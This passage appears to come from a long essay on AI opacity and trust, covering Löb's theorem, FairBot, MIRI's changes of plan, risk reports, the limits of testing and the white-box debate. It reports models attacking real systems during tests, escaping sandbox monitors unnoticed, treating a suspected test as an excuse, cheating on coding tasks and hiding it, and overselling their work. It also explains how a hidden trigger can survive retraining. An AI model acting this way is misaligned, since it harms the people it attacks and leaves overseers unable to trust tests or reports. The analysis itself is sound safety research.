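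Agents that reason with probabilities may escape Löb's obstacle, since an agent can be 99.9% confident in its successor without proving anything. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong in 2013, but note that he did not show that any such agent tiles. They sketch some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. But an earlier system for reasoning about its own probabilities, by Paul Christiano, has a version of the procrastination paradox.

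An AI can attach a proof to each rewrite and submit it to a fixed checker, as critics of the tiling research suggested, as long as it never has to replace the checker or prove that the checker is sound. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working example, a stack of interpreters (programs that run other programs) that can change their own rules while running. Anyone may propose a change, including a language model, but the system accepts it only with a proof that all existing programs will behave as before. The kernel of the proof checker Lean checks that proof. One accepted change lets a number act as a multiplication instruction, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24 while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof for it exists.

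Amin has in effect built a small version of what the classical plan called for, in which a language model could generate the rewrites. It works because "existing programs behave as before" has an exact meaning for an interpreter. Nobody has written a comparably exact definition of what it means for an AI to remain benevolent.

### Programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem is an obstacle to an agent trusting its successor, but it can help two separate agents trust each other. Establishing trust between separate agents was the other main use for readable source code in the theory.

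In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets more than 2 and the cooperator gets less than 1. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own points will both defect. Now suppose each player submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing.

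The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Others had already found this program when the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two copies of it are in what he called a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a single comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other.

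Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano Arithmetic that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each write a FairBot in a different programming language. Each program waits for a proof about the other, so one might expect both searches to fail. Let A be "Alder's program cooperates" and B be "Birch's program cooperates". Then arithmetic proves:

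```
□A → B                          from Birch's code
□B → A                          from Alder's code
□(A and B) → (□A and □B)        a proof of both is a proof of each
□(A and B) → (A and B)          from the three lines above
A and B                         by Löb's theorem
```

The fourth line has the form "□φ → φ", so Löb's theorem turns it into a proof that both programs cooperate. Given enough time, each program finds such a proof and cooperates. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. The result holds even though the firms wrote their code differently, because the argument uses only what each program does.

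Alder can't profit from switching to a program that defects. Assuming that arithmetic proves nothing false, Birch's FairBot would find no proof that the new program cooperates, so it would defect too, and Alder would get 1 point instead of 2. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same pairing as its example of a program equilibrium.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could safely defect and score more. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but not with an unconditional cooperator. It has to look for the extra proof in a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects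 against a program that always defects requires showing that Peano Arithmetic contains no proof of the false claim that this program cooperates, and Peano Arithmetic can't prove that about itself.

Real programs can't search through infinitely many proofs, but a version of FairBot that checks every proof up to a fixed length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. This follows from a bounded version of Löb's theorem.

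### A language model and its successor

The tiling agents and FairBot depend on the same conditions. Each agent is modeled as an exact mathematical object, has a formally defined goal or test for its actions, and acts only when it finds a proof. Its code must also be simple enough, or written carefully enough, for someone to find the proof. No general method can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way, but designers who write the program themselves can avoid this problem by choosing a program that suits the proof, as Dijkstra recommended.

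Suppose a present-day language model helps train its successor. It writes some of the training code and examples, grades the new model's answers, and advises the company on whether to release it.

The successor will be an exact mathematical object, but its weights don't exist yet when the older model writes the training code. The older model might prove that the code calculates gradients correctly, which would show that training follows the intended procedure, but the company would learn very little from this about what the resulting network will try to do. Once the weights exist, it is possible to prove some narrow properties of them. In the tiling papers, by contrast, the parent writes the successor's decision rule and can quote it in the proof.

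The company also lacks a formal goal. It may have instructions in English and an exact numerical reward for training. But a network trained on a reward doesn't necessarily adopt it as a goal, so a proof about the reward would not be a proof about the network's goal.

The language model also doesn't act on proofs. It can write a proof that a checker accepts, but it doesn't need one before it approves an example or recommends a release. The company could put a fixed checker around the model, as Amin did with her interpreters, but would then have to specify what the checker should look for in the successor. Löb's theorem is no obstacle to such a model, because the model never tries to prove its successor trustworthy.

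The model can still check its successor as a human examiner would, by testing it, reading its answers and reporting problems. These checks are fallible, so the compounding argument applies again, though with smaller numbers. If each of ten successive models has an independent 1% chance of acquiring a bad goal that nobody notices, the chance that at least one does is a little under 10%. The company can also keep the old weights and discard a model that turns out badly, which was assumed to be impossible in the argument about rapid self-rewriting.

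But the errors would probably not be independent. If the older model has a mistaken idea of good behaviour, it may pass the mistake on through the examples it writes and the answers it rewards, then overlook the mistake when it examines the newer model. Every generation may therefore depend on the first model's judgement, which nobody has proved anything about, whereas Yudkowsky wanted every rewrite to rest on one set of axioms that people had already checked.

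## How the assumption fell and what replaced proof in practice

MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014 and changed direction several times over the next ten years. It usually explained why, so its announcements show fairly clearly how the people who had most wanted a readable AI stopped trying to build one. Meanwhile, the companies that train large networks developed their own ways of arguing, short of proof, that a model is safe enough to release.

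### MIRI's changes of plan

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked for a formal understanding of any advanced AI before people relied on it. They meant an exact statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve and an explanation of why that system should solve it. Their model was chess, which had a formal description of the kind that general intelligence lacked. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves. No computer can finish that search, but anyone who knows the idea can say what a practical chess program approximates and judge its shortcuts accordingly.

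They accepted that people might build superintelligence without one, using "poorly understood heuristics", but thought it unlikely that anyone could then align it, meaning make it reliably pursue beneficial goals. They wrote that the work would be useful whether smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or a hundred.

A year later, MIRI (2015) named deep neural networks as the current example of systems that researchers were improving without knowing why they worked. It called extensive testing essential but insufficient, citing a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting circuit lacked the capacitors a human designer would use. Its metal tracks acted as a radio aerial, and it amplified a signal from a nearby computer. It worked where it was tested but would have failed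 in a room with no computer, and a simulation that left out radio waves would not have revealed the problem.

In 2016 MIRI assigned half its team to machine learning. Recent progress suggested that fairly simple neural networks could be very powerful and general, so MIRI (2016) asked what would follow if similar techniques produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at reasoning in all areas. In slides for a talk that August, MIRI (2016) also assumed that AGI might arrive within 20 years.

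MIRI had changed the kind of system it studied, but it still wanted something close to proof. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) had in mind guarantees such as "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes." They returned to the story of the tank detector and described a better classifier, which would detect that its training pictures showed no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and refer such cases to a person before classifying them. Methods for building such classifiers existed, and some came with mathematical guarantees, but these generally assumed that later pictures would resemble the training pictures. If the Soviets heard about the classifier and disguised their tanks as American ones, as Taylor and colleagues imagined, that assumption would be false and the guarantee would no longer hold.

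This agenda became a lower priority within about a year. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) explains that the problems were still important but had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research. Senior staff had also come to think AGI was probably closer than they had believed, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017).

MIRI then tried to replace gradient descent. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, its executive director, argued that even if researchers made the systems of the time much more robust, an AGI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice". He compared training to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use birth control. A network trained towards one target might likewise pursue another. MIRI therefore wanted a new basis for optimisation, as widely applicable as gradient descent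 but transparent from the start. It kept most of the work private. It didn't try to match machine learning's efficiency, and Soares acknowledged that the new algorithms would not be classifying images any time soon.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed". Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, partly because the work was moving too slowly for the time they thought remained. He couldn't tell whether the researchers had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory was wrong. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the research.

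MIRI eventually turned to policy and public communication. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI now hoped to persuade governments and the public to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI.

Opacity alone can't explain these changes, because MIRI's view of it stayed about the same. Yudkowsky called neural networks opaque in 2006, and Soares said much the same in 2018. But the networks became more capable, which prompted the 2016 agenda, and AGI seemed closer, which helped to end the project of 2017 to 2020. If AGI had looked a century away, MIRI would still have considered opaque networks dangerous, but it could have kept looking for an alternative. Its researchers could also have worked on the systems that companies were actually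 building, even with the same short deadline, if those systems had been readable.

The failure is also weak evidence about whether a readable AI is possible. A small organisation tried for about four years, mostly in private, and its director could not say what had gone wrong.

### An argument made of probabilities

Companies kept training and releasing networks that nobody could prove safe. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, often before release.

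Developers publish evidence instead, with a written argument about what it supports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, is a detailed example. Part of it concerns misalignment, which roughly means that a model pursues ends its makers did not intend. The main claims are these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they can use covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is expected to do little harm.
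- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts may have escaped notice, but its expected harm is low.
- If a model does turn out to be misaligned, safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe, though Anthropic is less sure of this for misalignment that is both hidden and pervasive.

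Anthropic supports the third claim in four ways: its record with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the details of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of the finished models. Each alone justifies at most "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they are supposed to justify "very unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they don't all fail together, but these might. Anthropic's good record depends partly on having assessed the earlier models correctly, so a blind spot in its methods would weaken both the record and the new assessment.

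An argument of this kind also has to change when new evidence comes in. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It did so because the company's models had attacked real computer systems in a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

### What a clean test record can establish

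Behavioural tests are very good at showing that a failure is possible, and they can do so without a theory of the model's goals. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the internet connected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

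A test that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Statisticians arrive at the 95% limit of about 3/n, for n trials without a failure, by treating the trials as independent and finding the failure rate p at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n          because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small
```

If the true failure rate were higher than about 3/n, fewer than one in twenty runs of n tasks would finish without a failure. A run of 300 tasks without a failure therefore puts the upper limit at about 1%, and a run of 3,000 puts it at about 0.1%.

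This isn't very reassuring for a widely used model. If a company runs 10,000 tests and sees no serious failures, the limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If the model then handles 100 million similar tasks, that limit would allow as many as 30,000 serious failures.

The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they catch only a fraction d of them, the limit rises to 3/(d·n), so missing half the failures doubles it. Testers can easily miss some. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have reached the internet and found three break-ins to real systems, but the search had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the company later found a fourth (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

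Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million, and three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. In UK AISI's exercise, with the internet connected and a different model, the rate of unsanctioned actions was about one in five. These figures cover somewhat different kinds of misconduct, but most of the gap probably comes from which situations were counted. To predict how a model will behave in a new job, a company has to know which of those situations the job resembles.

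Testing is weakest in the cases where Yudkowsky and his colleagues wanted proof, because testers can't draw a random sample from the behaviour of an AI more powerful than any that exists yet. They can only test something else and argue that the result applies to the more powerful one.

### When the model suspects a test

Until recently, testers could at least assume that a system couldn't distinguish a test from real use. A circuit with a hidden aerial, for example, behaves the same whether or not an engineer is measuring it. But current language models often detect that a task looks artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

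UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a model behaves well whenever it has this suspicion and that it never has it in ordinary use. Let a be the share of tests in which it suspects something. A failure can then show up only in the remaining (1 − a)·n tests, so the limit on the failure rate becomes:

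```
p < 3 / ((1 − a) · n)
```

If the model suspects 96% of the tests (a = 96%), 10,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 400 that it doesn't suspect. The upper limit on the rate of serious failures rises from 0.03% to 0.75%, so over 100 million tasks the record is compatible with up to 750,000 serious failures instead of 30,000. If the model suspects every test, the record sets no limit, however many tests the company adds.

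The same problem affects the argument in the risk report. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic thought, before testing, that there was a 10% chance of a hidden bad goal, and that its tests would expose such a goal four times out of five and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would lower the chance to about 2%. If the tests would expose the goal only one time in five because the model suspected it was being tested, a clean result would lower the chance to only about 8%. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

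The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently when it suspects a test. A model can consider the possibility and carry on as before, which is what Anthropic asks of Claude. To look for signs that the suspicion affects behaviour, Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 had an investigator examine each transcript using tools that read the model's internal states, and a second model scored the findings. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the readings connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. The complaint is fair, because without that estimate nobody outside the company can tell how much weight to give a clean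 test record.

It isn't obvious whether suspecting a test makes a model behave better or worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated UK AISI's hacking exercise in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people. The idea of being in a test seems to have served as an excuse for bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

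Bad behaviour still counts against a model that suspects it is being tested, but good behaviour is weaker evidence in its favour than it used to be. Dijkstra's warning about the limits of testing applies more strongly to models that can recognise a test, which the programs he was writing about could not do.

### Watching the model at work

Monitoring avoids part of this problem because it takes place during real use. A second program, often another language model, reads what the first model does and tries to stop harmful actions before they take effect. The monitor doesn't need to know the first model's goals or predict its behaviour, but it must recognise a harmful action in time. A company can measure how often it succeeds only by running tests.

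UK AISI ran one such test in a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. The monitor saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. The results come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out escaped without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

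Many monitors also read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This only helps if the important reasoning is in that text. When UK AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. A model that can do this much without writing anything could also plan a fair amount in its activations, where a monitor that reads text would not see it.

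Audits of a model's internals are meant to cover this gap. They may reveal a suspicion or an intention that the model never writes down, as Anthropic's audit seems to have done with a model's awareness that it was being tested. But an audit that finds no problem is informative only if the tools would have detected one, which depends on how much of the network people can read.

Someone has to judge whether this evidence is sufficient. Anthropic had Claude review the risk assessment, which can help catch mistakes in the reasoning but is hardly independent. It also asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the part about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on the report. Anthropic had the right to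 veto publication or remove passages, but removed nothing. The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it described, but they had to trust that the description was accurate.

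## Two kinds of opacity: no access and no understanding

METR's reviewers had only Anthropic's report to work from, so they couldn't look inside a model for signs of a hidden bad goal. Anthropic has every weight and can record any activation, but it can't simply read a goal off the numbers either. The models were opaque to both groups, for different reasons. With a copy of the weights, the reviewers would have had access to the models but would still have had Anthropic's problem of understanding them.

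### Opaque to whom, and about what

Philosophers usually start from a definition that Paul Humphreys (2009) gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. He was writing about scientific simulations, most of which carry out far more calculations than any person or group could follow. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, every "epistemically relevant" element of it. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

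Humphreys left the meaning of "relevant" fairly open. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, proposed that an element is relevant if the agent can cite it to explain the system's output or another element. Relevance therefore varies from person to person. At a bank that uses a trained system to judge loan risk, a teller needs to know what goes in the income field, while an engineer repairing the system needs to know what happens between that field and the risk score.

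Zednik also treats "could not know" as a practical limit, set by the agent's time, money and computing power. Even essential opacity therefore need not be permanent, because better tools can reduce what is impossible to know. Humphreys allowed for something similar when he wrote that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists now have to simulate.

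The definition is very strict in one respect. X has to know *all* the relevant elements, so a programmer who has forgotten what one important line does is facing an opaque program. It is more useful to take one question at a time. Suppose a person cannot answer some question about an AI system:

- The system is inaccessible to her if she can't answer because she can't obtain its internals, such as the weights, the activations or the code around them.
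- The system is unintelligible to her if she has all of these and still can't answer.

An outsider who can't answer a question about a model may lack access, understanding, or both. If she could answer it once given everything on the developer's computers, she lacked only access. With the weights and enough hardware, for example, she could find out which numbers changed between two versions of a model. But she might still not know why the newer version answers a question differently, or whether some untried prompt would make it reveal a password.

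Jenna Burrell (2016) listed three sources of opacity in machine learning, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Secrecy prevents people from accessing a system. Technical illiteracy prevents only some people from understanding it, and they can get help. An office manager who can't read the four-line invoice program can take a course or ask a programmer. Complexity is harder to remedy because experts can't understand the system either. Burrell attributed this to a mismatch between how machine learning optimises, over a huge number of dimensions, and how people reason.

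### Transparent arithmetic, opaque explanation

Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, leaves out secrecy and lack of training and asks what a skilled person might still fail to know. She distinguishes three kinds of knowledge:

- Algorithmic transparency, which she also calls functional, means knowing the rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that rule.
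- Run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

Someone can have one of these without the others. Jon Bentley knew the algorithm for binary search and how his program carried it out, but he overlooked the limits of 32-bit integers. In Creel's own example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon and corrupt the data, which nobody could discover by reading the code.

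A reader can have all three kinds of knowledge about the seven-number invoice network. She can state the rule, explain how the hidden unit helps carry it out, and calculate every value for a given message. She can still do the calculation for a larger network. Creel accepts that someone with the weights could, at least for smaller networks, follow an image through every neuron to the final classification. But that person still wouldn't know the rule or how much each neuron contributed to the result.

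For a large language model, even doing the calculation by hand is hopeless. A typical model with 100 billion weights does roughly one multiplication per weight for each word or piece of a word it produces. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about 3,200 years to get a single word that the computer produces almost at once. She would also have traced only how the model handled one input, which Creel argues is a poor substitute for knowing how it treats inputs in general.

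Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes neural networks as fully transparent mathematically but "largely semantically unintelligible". He compares them with linear regression, a simple statistical method whose numbers have plain meanings. If a regression predicts monthly rent as 200 + 12 × (floor area in square metres), the 12 means that each extra square metre adds 12 to the predicted rent. A neural network's inputs and outputs usually have such meanings too. But Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, finds no good general reason to believe that the individual units and weights in between do.

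Humphreys wrote in later work that the computer constructs the details of a neural network's internal representations, as Ratti (2026) discusses in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. In Ratti's example, a psychiatrist preparing brain scans for a program might tell it to use the thickness of the cortex, a measurement that other psychiatrists understand. A network can instead construct its own measurements from the pixels, and there may be no word for what they measure.

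An opaque network may still contain something to understand. Zednik points out that many networks learn high-level representations that don't correspond neatly to single weights, and that these are probably more useful than the weights for explaining behaviour. Researchers have to find these representations first, and they have only partly succeeded, as a later section describes.

### How training got there

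A person may also fail to understand how training produced a network. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) calls this learning opacity. It doesn't come from a lack of access. Unlike weather forecasters, who can't measure the atmosphere exactly, someone who trains a network has the exact starting weights, the data and the rule for updating the weights. She can still find it very hard to predict, even roughly, how the training will go.

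Stein and Raidl trace part of the difficulty to small differences that grow. They illustrate this with a formula that biologists use to model populations:

```
x_next = 4 · x · (1 − x)

start at 0.51:  after 10 steps, x ≈ 0.530
start at 0.52:  after 10 steps, x ≈ 0.996
```

The evidence cited for neural networks concerns how their random starting weights are chosen. In one experiment, a fairly small change in the method changed the error on new examples by as much as 12%. In another, the same network learned its task with one method but failed to learn it at all with a different one.

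During training, the correction to one weight generally depends on the values of the others, so every correction alters the ones that follow. The training data can also have surprising effects. Stein and Raidl cite a study in which an invisibly small change to a single training image changed the trained network's predictions for 16 out of 30 test images.

They conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because a learning process without these properties would no longer be the same kind of learning. That is plausible, but their argument doesn't support the further claim that trying to reduce opacity, other than by building interpretable systems from the outset, "might be a pipe dream". People can still study what an unpredictable process produces. Rumelhart and colleagues, for example, could explain their exclusive-or network afterwards, even though it didn't match the design they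 had drawn by hand.

### Five cases

The distinction between inaccessibility and unintelligibility is most useful for deciding what would help. The following cases all get called "black boxes" at times, or invite the comparison:

| Case | Who lacks what | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A model reached only through an interface | Users lack the weights and activations. The developer has them but lacks a full explanation. | Giving outside examiners access, which puts them in the developer's position |
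| A downloadable model | Users have the weights but often lack the training data and code. Nobody has a full explanation. | Publishing the training records, and research on the network itself |
| A compiled program without its source | Users have the machine instructions but lack the readable version. | Getting the source from its owner, or reverse-engineering the program |
| A huge legacy codebase | Engineers have all the source, but none of them knows how all the parts interact. | Documentation, tests, and rewriting the program in simpler parts |
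| The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* | Biologists have the wiring diagram but lack some measurements and an agreed explanation. | More measurements and better theories |

Access is sometimes enough to make a program understandable. COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is opaque to outsiders because it is proprietary. Doboszewski and Elder report that, judging by its documentation, it isn't too complex to understand, so publishing it could remove most of the opacity. Publishing a large language model would not do the same. James Henry (2026) draws the same distinction in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*. He writes that someone who can only send a model text and read its replies is limited by access, not by the technology. Anyone who holds the weights can read the model's internal state layer by layer, though the science of interpreting it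 is immature.

Downloading a model doesn't necessarily give a researcher full access to it. To study how the model learned, the researcher would also need the learning algorithm, its settings, the source code and the training data. A company can publish the weights and keep all of these secret.

A compiled program without its source code is opaque in both ways. Its machine instructions are hard to understand, but someone else may have a readable version they could share, whereas a neural network has no such version.

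The legacy codebase is an awkward case for the early Friendly AI plan because people wrote every line of it and may still not understand it. Creel describes climate models that scientists build from separate models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation. To make the parts work together, programmers add local fixes, called kludges, that have no theoretical justification. Nobody can explain what a kludge represents in the real climate, since its only purpose is to stop something from breaking. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey also found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about when they ran the same calculation in two standard cosmology packages. Writing an AI's source code by hand therefore does not guarantee that anyone understands the AI. Designers would have to write the code so that people could reason about it, as Dijkstra recommended, and keep it that way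 through years of changes.

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Henry points out that researchers have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does. He concludes that incomplete understanding is ordinary in science and doesn't make the worm a black box. The comparison is slightly unfair to the biologists, because a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not exactly how each connection behaves. The makers of a neural network know the strength of every connection and can rerun the network as often as they like, but they still can't fully explain it. This suggests that missing measurements are only part of the reason the worm isn't fully understood.

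### The white-box argument

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers who expect AI to be fairly easy to control, argue that neural networks are "white boxes" because developers can read and change every number in them. Nobody can do anything like that to a brain. Parents and teachers can influence a child only through what the child sees, hears and feels, whereas developers choose all of a model's training data and decide exactly what to reward. They can also try thousands of prompts on the model without it remembering any of them, then restore it to its original state and try something else.

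The argument is strongest for gradients. Suppose a developer wants to know how a small change to each weight would affect a model's error, but can only adjust the weights and watch the output. With 100 billion weights, she would need to run the model 100 billion times, plus once for comparison. Backpropagation calculates all 100 billion effects together, using roughly as much computation as three runs. This is possible only because the computer has access to everything inside the network.

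Gradients can be useful even when nobody can explain the network. Duede describes how mathematicians trained a neural network to predict an algebraic property of a knot from its geometric properties. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The mathematicians then used gradients to calculate how sensitive its error was to each geometric property, and found that three of them mattered most. This narrowed their search for a mathematical relationship, and they formulated a conjecture without first working out the network's rule.

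Critics replied to Belrose and Pope that having access to a network is different from understanding it. One compared a trained network to a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, and thought most software engineers would call an enormous compiled program closer to a black box than a white box, even if they had the whole file. Belrose answered that engineers can retrain a network to do all sorts of things but can't easily change what compiled code does. The critic objected that being easy to modify is a separate property from being understood. A sealed box may have adjustment knobs on the outside. An old thermostat with a broken dial can't be adjusted, even though anyone can learn in half a minute how its metal strip bends and works the switch.

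The critic is right about the term "white box", which suggests that people know how a thing works, while Belrose's evidence mostly shows that they can adjust it. But her argument doesn't depend on the term. She thinks that training with gradients is enough to align AI adequately, and that understanding the network would be a bonus. In a comment on *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose*, she said she expected this to hold for a wide range of AI systems, not only language models, as long as developers align them by "white-box optimization" and don't rely on incentives or prompts.

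People can shape things successfully without understanding them. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can likewise trust an opaque program to reconstruct images of black holes, provided that other methods independently check the results. That condition is harder to meet for a language model, which may recognise that somebody is checking it.

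### What retraining can miss

Gradient descent can correct only errors that affect its measurements. The invoice network shows how a fault might escape. Suppose someone gives the accounts office a version with an extra input, x₃, which is 1 if the message contains the word "urgent" and 0 if it doesn't:

```
y = s(6.3 − 4.2·x₁ − 4.2·x₂ − 9.4·h − 8·x₃)
```

On messages without the word "urgent", this network behaves exactly like the old one. But if a message with that word mentions an invoice and no receipt, the sum drops from 1.96 to −6.04 and the output from 0.88 to 0.002, so the office gets no warning. Suppose the office then retrains the network on thousands of messages, none of which contain the word. The correction to the new weight is proportional to x₃, which is 0 for all of these messages, so the weight stays at −8 even though the office has complete access to the network and accurate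 gradients.

The office could add urgent messages to the training data, if somebody thought of it. It could also find the −8 and change it to 0, which is easy when the network has only eight numbers. In a network with hundreds of billions, somebody would have to understand the network well enough to know which ones to change.

Belrose has suggested another remedy for unwanted behaviour that might survive retraining, which is to train a new network from scratch on examples generated by the retrained one. This would work here because the new network's weight for "urgent" would start near 0 and, with no urgent examples, stay there. But the method takes a lot of computing for a large model, and the new network would still learn any fault that showed up in the examples.

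Large networks are less tidy than this. Most of their weights help with many kinds of input, so retraining on ordinary messages might also improve or worsen how a network handles urgent ones. Many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which would gradually move the −8 toward zero. How often faults survive in practice is an empirical question.

MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* lists bad behaviour in models that their developers had trained to behave well. One user reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, apologised when caught, and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. MIRI also quotes a 2026 observation that current models regularly oversell their work and play down problems. A list of failures can't show how often training succeeds, and developers do train models to refuse many harmful requests.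 But the cheating illustrates a general weakness of training, which may reward faults that the people or programs grading a model's work can't detect.

Access and gradients give developers a great deal of control over behaviour they can recognise and reproduce in training. They help much less with failures that appear only in conditions training never covered, like the one in Yudkowsky's smile-detector story.

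### What access is enough for

Some of what the classical theorists wanted from source code requires only access. Two companies could check whether their weights are identical, just as the simplest cooperative program in the Prisoner's Dilemma checks whether the other program's source code matches its own. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, which requires much more than a copy of the file.

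With access, people can also undo changes, as long as they keep control of the computers and a copy of the old weights. A company can subtract the old weights from the new ones to list every change. But the list doesn't show whether the model's goal is still the same, so this falls well short of following a rewrite in the sense Yudkowsky intended.

The weights also give the exact mathematical description that any proof about the network must start from. But even a developer who can examine and edit every part of a trained network can't assume that any one part contains its goal. Early Friendly AI designers expected to know which part of their system held the goal.

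## Could a capable AI have been built readable?

Many writers on LessWrong blame the opacity of current AI on the kind of system that companies chose to build. They call trained networks "giant inscrutable matrices" (a matrix is a table of numbers), which suggests that someone could have built an equally capable AI out of something easier to read. Others think that any highly capable AI would have turned out unreadable. They argue roughly as follows:

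1. The world is complicated.
2. A system that can act well in most of the world has to store a good deal of that complexity.
3. People find any store that large hard to read, whatever its format.

If they are right, the only way to avoid opaque AI was to build no highly capable AI at all.

### Where would a readable AI keep its facts?

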